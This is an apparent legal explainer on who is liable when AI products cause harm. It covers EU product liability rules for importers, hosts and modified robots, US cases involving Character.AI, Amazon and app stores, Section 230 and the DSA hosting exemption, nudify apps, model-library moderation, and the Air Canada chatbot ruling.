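A platform that acts as an importer or distributor is liable like any other importer or distributor, whatever impression it gives customers. This may matter for stores that supply the customer's licence in their own name. Immunity for hosting other people's material is a separate defence with its own conditions.

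Model libraries can also avoid liability because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the preamble, offering such software on an open repository does not normally count as making it available. Supplying it for a price does count, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. If a business builds a hobbyist's free model into its product, the business is liable for the defects, not the hobbyist. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a tool on its own website. Januschewsky is unsure but would not rely on it, since the company's business purpose probably matters more than the tool being free.

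### How a host becomes the manufacturer

A company that puts its name on a product can be liable for defects in it, even if another company made it. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case under the 1985 directive, a coffee machine made in Romania by a Philips subsidiary had caused a fire in Finland. Philips had let the subsidiary put the Philips name on the machine. The Court of Justice held that this was enough to make Philips a producer, even if it did not present itself as one in any other way.

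A retailer that sells a chatbot under its own brand has a weak argument for blaming the company that built it. A shopping centre that puts a sash with its logo on a hired robot has a better argument, at least if the maker's name remains visible, because visitors are likely to take the sash for advertising. The centre would weaken that argument if it painted over the maker's name and named the robot after itself.

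A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the risk. The AI Act has a separate test, so a host's modification could be substantial under one test but not the other.

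Liability depends largely on who controlled the change. A manufacturer keeps control if it authorises an addition or consents to it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making additions technically possible, recommending some brands or failing to forbid others. A robot maker is therefore likely to remain liable for a skill from its official store, while a rental firm is likely to become liable for a skill it found on an open directory.

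Repairs and other work that do not substantially modify a product create no liability under the directive. A company that has made a substantial modification can still avoid liability if it proves the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. To prove this, it would need good records from before and after the change.

The original manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates within its control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, even if the product was fine when it left the factory. This partly solves the problem of a host that tests one version of a robot and unknowingly shows another. If an overnight update was defective, the manufacturer that sent it is liable even if it sold the robot two years earlier.

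### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, and the preamble mentions the behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manual telling operators to keep everyone five metres away would not necessarily protect the maker of a robot for children's parties.

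Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so the maker of Matthias's galloping robot pet could owe compensation even though nobody foresaw the gallop. The maker might try the development risk defence, which applies where the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but learning machines are by now well known to do unexpected things. Some countries, such as Finland, do not allow the defence.

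Operator error is more of an obstacle for families. If someone pressed the wrong button, as Evolver said happened with its robot in Shenzhen, the machine may have done what its maker promised. The family could reply that such mistakes are foreseeable, and that a robot able to kick at head height should stop when a person is within reach. If a court accepts this, the operator's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, because the directive does not allow liability to be reduced for what third parties did.

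The injured person still bears the burden of proof, but once the claim is plausible, a court must now order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to compile its data into new documents and to present them in a form people can understand. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Such a rule would have put the family in Xiangyang, which asked for the robot's logs and received none, in a better position, but only once they went to court.

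A court must also presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a rule requiring it to keep logs
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. For complicated products, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely. Claimants suing over an AI system do not have to explain how it works to show that proof is difficult. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording for this rule, which may make it easier to invoke there. Defendants can rebut any of these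 presumptions.

The disclosure rule has a serious weakness for hosted systems, because it covers only evidence the defendant has. An importer cannot hand over logs that the robot sent straight to its maker's servers abroad, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The family would then have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases and use other evidence, such as a visitor's video, to show that a defect was likely.

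### The hired robot on the ladder

Suppose the robot in the running case reached the EU after December 8, 2026, the country has passed its law, and a court finds that the machine should have stopped when the child came within reach. The manufacturer then owes the full €400,000, but it is outside the EU and may not pay. If the rental firm bought the robot directly from the manufacturer, the firm is probably the importer and owes the same sum even if it did nothing wrong. If the firm bought the robot from an EU dealer, it is at most a distributor and can avoid strict liability by naming the dealer within a month.

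The agent skill could change this result if it made the robot swing its arms in a way the maker had not assessed. The rental firm may then have become the manufacturer of a modified robot, regardless of where it bought the original. In that case, the firm could avoid liability only by proving that the defect was in a part the skill did not affect, such as a distance sensor.

The skill's author may be liable as the maker of a defective component, but not if the skill was open-source and the author gave it away as a hobby. Liability is also less certain if the skill consists only of written instructions, because the preamble excludes mere information. The online store is an unlikely defendant, since it probably listed the author's name and its customer was a business. The supplier of the voice model could be liable only if the voice assistant triggered the movement, for example by mistaking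 a shout for a command.

The organiser and the shopping centre are not among the parties liable under product liability law, because they put the robot in front of the public but did not supply it to anyone. To hold them liable, the family has to bring a negligence claim.

### Hosts and prototypes outside the ladder

The Court of Justice has ruled on a defendant rather like the organiser. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a hospital in Besançon. The hospital had used the mattress but had not made or supplied it, and the court held that its liability fell outside the 1985 directive. France was therefore free to apply its own rule, which made public hospitals liable for defective equipment even when they were not at fault. The new directive also leaves other grounds of liability to national law, so a country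 could probably impose similar liability on venues that put on robot shows.

Hiring out a robot is harder to classify. A rental firm that hands over a robot for a weekend supplies it for use and looks like a distributor. One that sends its own operator and takes the robot back afterwards can argue that it sold a performance, which is a service. It might even argue that it never placed the robot on the market and so is not an importer. The 1985 directive expressly covered companies that imported products for hire or leasing, but the new definition does not mention either, and a court may have to settle the point.

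A manufacturer may not be liable for a prototype. It escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and showing a machine at a trade fair under controlled conditions does not place it on the market. But a product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A visitor scalded by a prototype serving coffee at a stand could therefore argue that it had been put into service.

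An older case, *Veedfald* (2001), gives that argument some support. A Danish hospital's pharmacy had made a fluid that ruined a donated kidney. The hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, as the 1985 directive required for liability, because the fluid had not left its control. The Court of Justice disagreed because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. An exhibitor would answer that it was only demonstrating its machine, not providing a service.

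### Harms that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they do not use for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

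It is hard to say whether bad advice makes a product defective. In *KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the paper. An AI museum guide that gives a visitor dangerous medical advice also causes harm through information, but it is software, which now counts as a product. A claimant would argue that a program that invents remedies is defective, while the museum's supplier would cite *KRONE*. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments under the new directive.

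In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that remain. It would have kept national fault rules but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did. These rules might have helped the child's family in a claim against the organiser, to whom none of the product directive's presumptions apply.

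The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development too, which might close the gap for prototypes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the Act does not provide compensation for injured people.

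### Google as a component maker in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, although members of Congress have proposed federal rules for AI. The traditional rule is stricter on hosts than Europe's tiered rules, because anyone in the business of selling a defective product, including a shop, can be strictly liable for it. Many states now protect retailers in some circumstances, for example if the injured person can sue the manufacturer.

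Many states also treat commercial rental like a sale. California's Supreme Court did so in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), after a defective ladder on a leased fuel truck injured a mechanic. In California, the rental firm in the running case could not avoid liability by blaming its dealer.

Whether these rules cover AI software is less certain. The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Google replied that it had neither designed nor run the app.

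In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The Court of Justice drew a similar line in *KRONE*, and hers is just as hard to apply to a system whose output is conversation.

She also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. American law allows this if the component is defective, or if its maker substantially participates in building it into a product and thereby makes that product defective. Garcia's allegations that Google contributed technology and worked closely with the company were enough at that stage. A cloud supplier that sells standard access to a model and never learns what its customer builds would be much harder to hold liable on the second ground.

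On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google had taken part or that the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Lawyers can cite the decision to argue that model suppliers share responsibility with the companies that use their models, but other courts are free to disagree.

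### Amazon and other sellers' products

American courts have more experience with online stores that sell other companies' goods. Heather Oberdorf, the plaintiff in *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), bought a dog collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. A ring on the collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. Two of three judges on a federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law. They considered whether Amazon was the only company left to sue, whether liability would encourage safety, whether Amazon was better placed than customers to keep dangerous goods out of circulation, and whether it could spread the cost.

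All four considerations could also apply to a store that offers skills by authors it cannot trace. But the full appeals court set the decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to decide the question, and the parties settled before that court ruled.

California went further in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), where a state appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. A Hong Kong company had sold the battery under another name through Fulfilled by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores and ships sellers' goods. The court held Amazon liable because it had placed itself between the seller and the customer, taken the payment, and controlled the terms of the sale. The court also rejected Amazon's claim to hosting immunity. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court reached a similar result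 for a hoverboard that Amazon had never stored.

The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), where a 19-month-old girl had swallowed a battery from a remote control sold through the same fulfilment programme. It held that Amazon was not a seller because Amazon never held and then transferred title to the remote. Under that test, an app store could take the payment and run the download without being a seller, as long as the licence came directly from the developer. The test would give the store's contracts more weight than its conduct, the reverse of the approach in *Bolger*.

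In Europe, a court would not need to decide whether Amazon "sold" anything in the two fulfilment cases. Because Amazon stored and dispatched the products, it would be a fulfilment service under Article 8, liable for a foreign seller's defective battery if there was no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) unanimously found that Amazon, through the same programme, was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 hazardous items from other sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and hairdryers without protection against electrocution. This made Amazon legally responsible for recalling them, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Concludes Amazon Is a CPSA "Distributor" of Products* (2024). The federal statute defines a distributor as someone to whom a product is "delivered or sold" for distribution, so legal title matters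 less than it did in Texas. Amazon argued that it only provided logistics, a role the statute exempts.

The commission finalised its order in January 2025, and Amazon sued. On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed the challenge. Amazon responded that it was committed to removing unsafe or recalled products, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon has 60 days from the judgment to appeal.

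The decision concerns recalls, not damages, so anyone injured by one of the hairdryers would still have to sue under state law. It matters most to stores that ship robots and other devices from their own warehouses. A store that offers only downloads can argue that nobody delivered a product to it in the ordinary sense, and would probably also rely on hosting immunity.

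## App stores, model libraries and the limits of hosting immunity

Unlike a shopping centre, an app store or model library can invoke hosting immunity, which in both the United States and the European Union shields online services from many claims over what other people post or offer through them. The American rule can protect a service that knew about harmful material and left it up, but the European one generally can't. Lawmakers designed both mainly for content such as forum posts and advertisements. Courts are still working out how far the rules protect a store that earns a commission on an app, or a service that runs somebody else's model on its own computers.

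### Section 230 and its test

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

The word "publisher" comes from defamation law. A newspaper can be liable for anything it prints, but a newsstand is liable only if it knew it was selling something defamatory. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a newsstand because it did not edit what users posted. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy enforced rules against obscenity. Services therefore had a reason not to moderate at all, since removing some posts could make them liable for any they missed. EPIC, a privacy group, calls this the moderator's dilemma in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae*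 (2026) and argues that Congress passed Section 230 to end it.

Many of the important cases go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It applies Section 230 if a claim meets three conditions:

- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app store
- the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker
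- the information came from someone else

Most disputes are about whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit said that courts should ask where the defendant's duty comes from and what it requires. A contractual duty, for example, does not depend on the defendant being a publisher. But if a service can meet its duty only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim. EPIC argues that Section 230 bars a claim only if the duty both comes from publishing and requires the service to remove content, while Apple and Google argue that either is enough.

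### Casino apps and the commission

The most important pending case for app stores concerns "social casino" apps, which imitate slot machines. Players get free chips and can buy more with real money, but can never cash out. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that one such game was illegal gambling under Washington state law. Players later sued Apple, Google and Meta, which handle the chip purchases on their platforms and keep 30 per cent of the money. The case isn't about AI, but its outcome would affect any store that takes a commission on AI apps.

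Judge Edward Davila ruled in 2022 that Section 230 barred claims about promoting casino-style apps and giving their developers business support. In *In re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), he held that it did not bar claims about processing the apps' payments. He called payment processing a general business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. The same gambling laws would apply to PayPal or Stripe, which are not generally regarded as publishers.

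Davila accepted that the stores might have to look at an app to know whether a payment was for gambling. But in his view monitoring was not their only option, because they could stop processing payments and let developers use other companies, though this might cost each store billions of dollars.

A platform that loses the immunity argument can still win the case on other grounds. Davila dismissed many claims under state laws that let gamblers recover their losses from the "winner", because an app store earns the same commission whether the player wins or loses. Only claims under the consumer protection laws of seven states remained against Apple.

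Apple appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case No. 25-7917. In its April 2026 brief, Apple argues that publishers and bookshops have always collected money for a work, kept a share and passed on the rest. Section 230 has no exception for paid content, so Apple thinks it should have the same protection whether an app's content is free or paid. It also says, without that protection, it would have to examine everything sold inside millions of apps and judge whether it was legal in each of the 50 states.

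Both sides rely on *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). Santa Monica had barred rental websites from completing bookings for unlicensed homes. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block this rule, because the websites could leave the listings up and refuse the bookings. Apple replies that a house is not information, and that the rental websites could check a city register, whereas there is no official list of illegal casino apps.

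Edelson PC's *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), written for the players, compares the stores to a casino's cashier's cage, where gamblers buy their chips. It argues that if a virtual chip counts as published content, a rental website could get around Santa Monica's rule by selling tokens that guests exchange for nights in unlicensed homes. It also says the stores could check payment requests, which are not public, without removing any apps.

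The token example answers Apple's point about houses well. But Apple has a strong reply to the comparison with PayPal, because the players have said that Apple's role goes well beyond that of a credit card company. If a card company would not be liable for the same payments, something other than processing them must make Apple liable, and Apple says that can only be its role as a publisher.

The trial court has paused the case during the appeal. The latest filing on EPIC's case page is dated July 17, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

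Even if the players win, the stores may not bear most of the cost. In July 2026 developers of casino apps objected to a tentative settlement in a similar case against Amazon. They said Amazon would pay just $2.5 million and leave them responsible for $140 million, according to Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*.

If the players win, a store that takes a commission on a chatbot app could also lose its immunity for those payments, while a directory that gives away agent skills would keep its immunity. That would be an odd result, because a free skill can be just as dangerous as a paid app, and its host may have done less to check it.

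Section 230 remains a serious obstacle to claims that do not focus on payments. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a case over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps on Google Play. The plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe, but the judge held that Section 230 barred their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

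Stores may also have to wait longer to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 therefore has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The casino case reached the Ninth Circuit early only because Davila certified his order for appeal and the court agreed to hear it. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that the August decision will expose online services to long and costly lawsuits. These lawsuits are a bigger problem for a small model library than for Apple, because legal fees alone could ruin the library.

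### "Nudify" apps

San Francisco is now using the argument about payments against AI apps. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or nearly nude image, usually without that person's consent. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could do this. Apple then removed 27 of them and Google removed 31, though Google later reinstated many, according to UltraViolet (2026), a women's rights group.

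Both stores already had rules against such content. Google's policy, for example, bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke. But in April the Tech Transparency Project reported that people could still find the apps by searching for words like "nudify" and "undress" (Bloomberg Law, *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them*, 2026). The searches turned up 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40 per cent of the results could undress women. The researchers had used a different method in January, so these figures do not show whether the number of nudify apps had risen or fallen since then.

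The April report also found that the stores helped people find the apps. Both ran paid advertisements for nudify apps in some search results and suggested search terms that led to more of them. The researchers put the apps' lifetime revenue at $122 million. At the usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, the two stores together would have earned roughly $18 million to $37 million.

The stores' liability for promoting the apps may depend on where someone sues. The Ninth Circuit treats recommendations as publishing, so Section 230 generally protects them. The court did so again in a 2026 case against Meta, although Edelson PC notes that all three judges joined separate opinions disagreeing with the result that precedent required. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which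 Section 230 does not protect.

On May 19, 2026, a coalition of 54 organisations led by UltraViolet asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. The same day, the federal Take It Down Act began requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The requirement does little about the apps that make these images, because they can produce new ones faster than victims can find and report them.

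San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu wrote to Apple and Google on July 17, giving them 28 days to remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's, and cut ties with their developers. Chiu had previously taken action against 16 deepfake websites. This time he stressed that the stores process payments for the apps and take a share, according to *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), an article from the security software company Malwarebytes.

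California already let people sue those who made or shared sexual deepfakes of them. In 2025 it extended the law to anyone who "knowingly facilitates" this conduct or recklessly aids it. Courts presume that a company has broken this rule if it provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography business running and does not stop within 30 days of receiving evidence about that business. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A letter like Chiu's is therefore both a warning and evidence, because a store that receives it can no longer say it did not know.

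However, Section 230 is federal law and overrides state laws that conflict with it. If Apple wins the casino appeal, Chiu will find it much harder to use California's law against the stores. If the players win, he will have a stronger position than they did, because he gave the stores a list of specific apps. The stores could stop processing payments for those 13 apps without examining millions of others, much as the rental websites could check Santa Monica's register. But his demand that the stores also remove the apps looks more like an attempt to control what they publish.

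Apple said it had removed three of the apps and begun closing the developers' accounts. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with such features. Malwarebytes concluded that ten of the 13 were still available, but that is correct only if Google had removed none of the five in its store. The deadline passed on August 14, and it is unclear whether the other apps were removed in time or whether the city will sue.

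### When a store removes an app

A store can also face a lawsuit for removing an app. Ex-Human, which makes the chatbot app Botify AI and the image app Photify AI, sued Apple after Apple removed both from the App Store. AppleInsider reports that Ex-Human also accuses Apple of withholding $500,000 in revenue. Ex-Human says Apple cited only "dishonest or fraudulent activity" and gave no details. It claims Apple wanted to protect its own image generator, Image Playground.

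AppleInsider doubts this and suspects the cause was a report in MIT Technology Review that Botify AI hosted sexualised chatbots claiming to be under 18. Ex-Human said its moderation had failed to filter them. Both of its apps were still on Google Play when AppleInsider wrote about the lawsuit.

Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but that protection may not fully cover Apple. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that it does not cover blocking a competitor's software to suppress competition. Section 230 also does not normally bar a claim that a store broke a contract by keeping a developer's money.

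A store can protect itself by recording which rule an app broke and the evidence for it. In the EU, it generally has to give the developer specific reasons for its decision, including the facts it relied on.

### The European hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content that a user stored with it, as long as it does not know about the content and acts promptly once it finds out. A claim for damages can also succeed if the host ignored facts that made the illegality obvious. "Illegal content" can include offers of unsafe products.

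A notice from the public can give the host this knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see that something is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A screenshot of an app offering to undress a classmate would probably be enough. A complaint that an agent skill sometimes makes robots move too fast might not be, because the host would first have to find out whether the skill or the robot was at fault.

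The DSA also addresses the moderator's dilemma. Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily checks content in good faith. So skills.sh can scan skills without becoming liable for everything the scans miss.

But a host can lose the exemption by taking too active a part in a sale. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can do this by promoting sellers' offers or helping to improve their presentation. Paid advertisements for nudify apps might therefore weaken an app store's claim to the exemption, especially if its staff reviewed them.

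A marketplace also loses the exemption from consumer protection claims if it appears to be the seller, the same test the Product Liability Directive applies to platforms. Apple's role in EU sales could weaken its claim to this exemption too.

A host that loses the exemption is liable only if another law, such as a national negligence rule, makes it responsible for the injury.

### Russmedia and personal data

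The exemption became less useful in December 2025, when the Court of Justice decided *Russmedia* (C-492/23). In 2018 someone had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

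This quick response would probably have protected Russmedia if the hosting exemption had been the only issue. But the court held that the company was also a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning it helped decide why and how the site used the woman's personal data. One reason was that its terms let it copy, change and pass on advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing advertisements, the site therefore had to identify those containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. If the company failed to do so, it could not use the hosting exemption as a defence.

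The court was applying an older version of the exemption, but its reasoning probably carries over because the DSA leaves the GDPR unchanged. The reasoning fits a model library well when a page there offers a model of a named woman's face, with sexual sample images. It fits an app store less well, because a nudify app's page usually contains nothing about the people whose photographs customers will later upload. The developer that processes those photographs has a much more serious data protection problem.

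*Russmedia* is also hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring. The court said its ruling did not require general monitoring, but a site can hardly identify sensitive advertisements without examining all of them in some way. Small hosts may decide it is cheaper to refuse pictures of people altogether.

### The AI Office and very large platforms

Since July 27, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been the only authority that supervises providers' compliance with the AI Act for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates services as very large when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists Google Play among the designated services, and Apple's App Store is another.

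This does not appear to bring every app in those stores under the AI Office. The software that ranks or recommends apps is part of the store, but a nudify app from another company is only sold there. If that app breaks the AI Act, its developer would usually answer to a national authority.

People can complain to the AI Office through an online form, but they have to give their names. The office can refer a complaint to a national authority with their consent. According to PPC Land, the office also gained powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

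The Commission can also act under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services. It can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. For Apple or Google, such a fine is a much greater threat than a single damages claim.

### Moderating model libraries

Model libraries are harder to moderate than app stores because one model can have many uses. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the early years at Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the image-model library Civitai. One of its examples is GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber trained on posts from a forum notorious for racist abuse. Hugging Face restricted access to the model in 2022 and then blocked downloads.

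A moderator can read an abusive post, but a model library cannot tell what a model will write or draw by inspecting the numbers in its file. The library has to test the model, trust the developer's description or wait for complaints. The same picture generator may also make harmless landscapes for one user and sexual images of a neighbour for another.

Some models have the much clearer purpose of producing images of particular people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 such models available to download, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. When a model's title is a real woman's name and its sample images are pornographic, a library can see the risk without testing the model.

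In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Payment companies can therefore change what a model library offers even where Section 230 protects the library from lawsuits. They can also make mistakes, and a developer whose lawful model is removed may have no right to appeal to them.

Removing a model stops new downloads from the library but does not affect copies that people already have. Someone can also upload the model elsewhere under a different name. A service that runs the model on its own computers has more control.

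### Listing a model and running it

If a library only offers a model for download, the user runs it on another computer, and the library does not see what the user asks for or what the model produces. But if the service runs the model itself, it receives each request, generates the answer on its own computers and sends it back. It can filter requests, keep logs, limit how many images someone makes and switch the model off for everyone. Some hosts do both, including Civitai, which has an image generator on its website, and Hugging Face, which lets people upload demonstrations that run on its computers.

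In the United States, a service that runs a model on its own computers has a harder time showing that the output came from someone else, as Section 230 immunity requires. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content counts as one of its providers. The service could argue that it supplies a neutral tool and that the user who typed the request is responsible for the result. The injured person could reply that the user wrote only a sentence and the service's computers made the picture. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but the court decided the case without ruling on the section.

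The injured person has the better argument if the output itself is unlawful, such as a false accusation or a fake nude image, because no user posted it for the service to store. The service has a stronger argument if the user supplied the harmful words and the model only corrected the spelling.

People can also sue a service over the design of its own product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Section 230 did not bar the claim because it did not depend on anything that other users had posted. Similarly, someone could argue that a service was negligent to run an image model without a filter for pictures of real people.

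The EU's Digital Services Act raises much the same problem. Its hosting exemption covers information that a user provides and asks the host to store. A model uploaded by its developer fits this description, but an answer that the host's computers generate fits it poorly. A host that runs the model may also have duties under the AI Act, depending on who decides how people use the model.

| What the service does | Section 230 | DSA hosting exemption |
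|---|---|---|
| Lists a free model or skill | Usually applies | Applies until the host knows of the illegality and fails to act |
| Lists an app and takes a commission | Disputed for payments | May apply, but not if the store takes too active a part |
| Runs a developer's uploaded model for users | Uncertain for the output | Likely for the stored model, doubtful for its output |
| Runs a model under its own name and instructions | Weak for the output | Unlikely for the output |

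Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, belongs in the last row. It is built into the social network X, and in January 2026 people used it to make an estimated 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, according to EPIC (2026). Apple and Google, which only offered the X and Grok apps for download, have a much stronger claim to hosting immunity than xAI, which developed the model itself rather than storing another developer's. Also in January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok.

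In the running case, the online store only listed the agent skill. If nobody had warned the store that the skill could make a robot swing its arms, the DSA's exemption would probably protect it from the family's claim. If another customer had sent the store a video of the same movement and it had left the skill up, it could lose that protection, but the family would still have to prove negligence or find another basis for its claim. The company that supplied the voice model, by contrast, runs the model on its own computers. If the voice assistant told the child to come closer, the supplier could not easily argue that it was merely storing somebody else's words.

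## Businesses that build another company's AI into their own service

A business that builds another company's AI into its own service usually answers to the public for what the system says and decides. It can rarely shift the blame to the vendor, the company that sold it the system and usually also developed it. The vendor may also be liable, particularly if its system makes decisions the business would otherwise make itself, or if the vendor promised more than the system could do. Most of the law comes from a handful of North American disputes, and the clearest ruling concerned a claim for 880 Canadian dollars.

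### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. But Air Canada's policy was to refuse applications made after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. The airline would not pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

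Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was wrong or misleading and that relying on it was reasonable.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The argument was weak even if the chatbot counted as an agent,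 because a company is normally liable for what its agents tell customers on its behalf.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision does not settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. Rivers awarded C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

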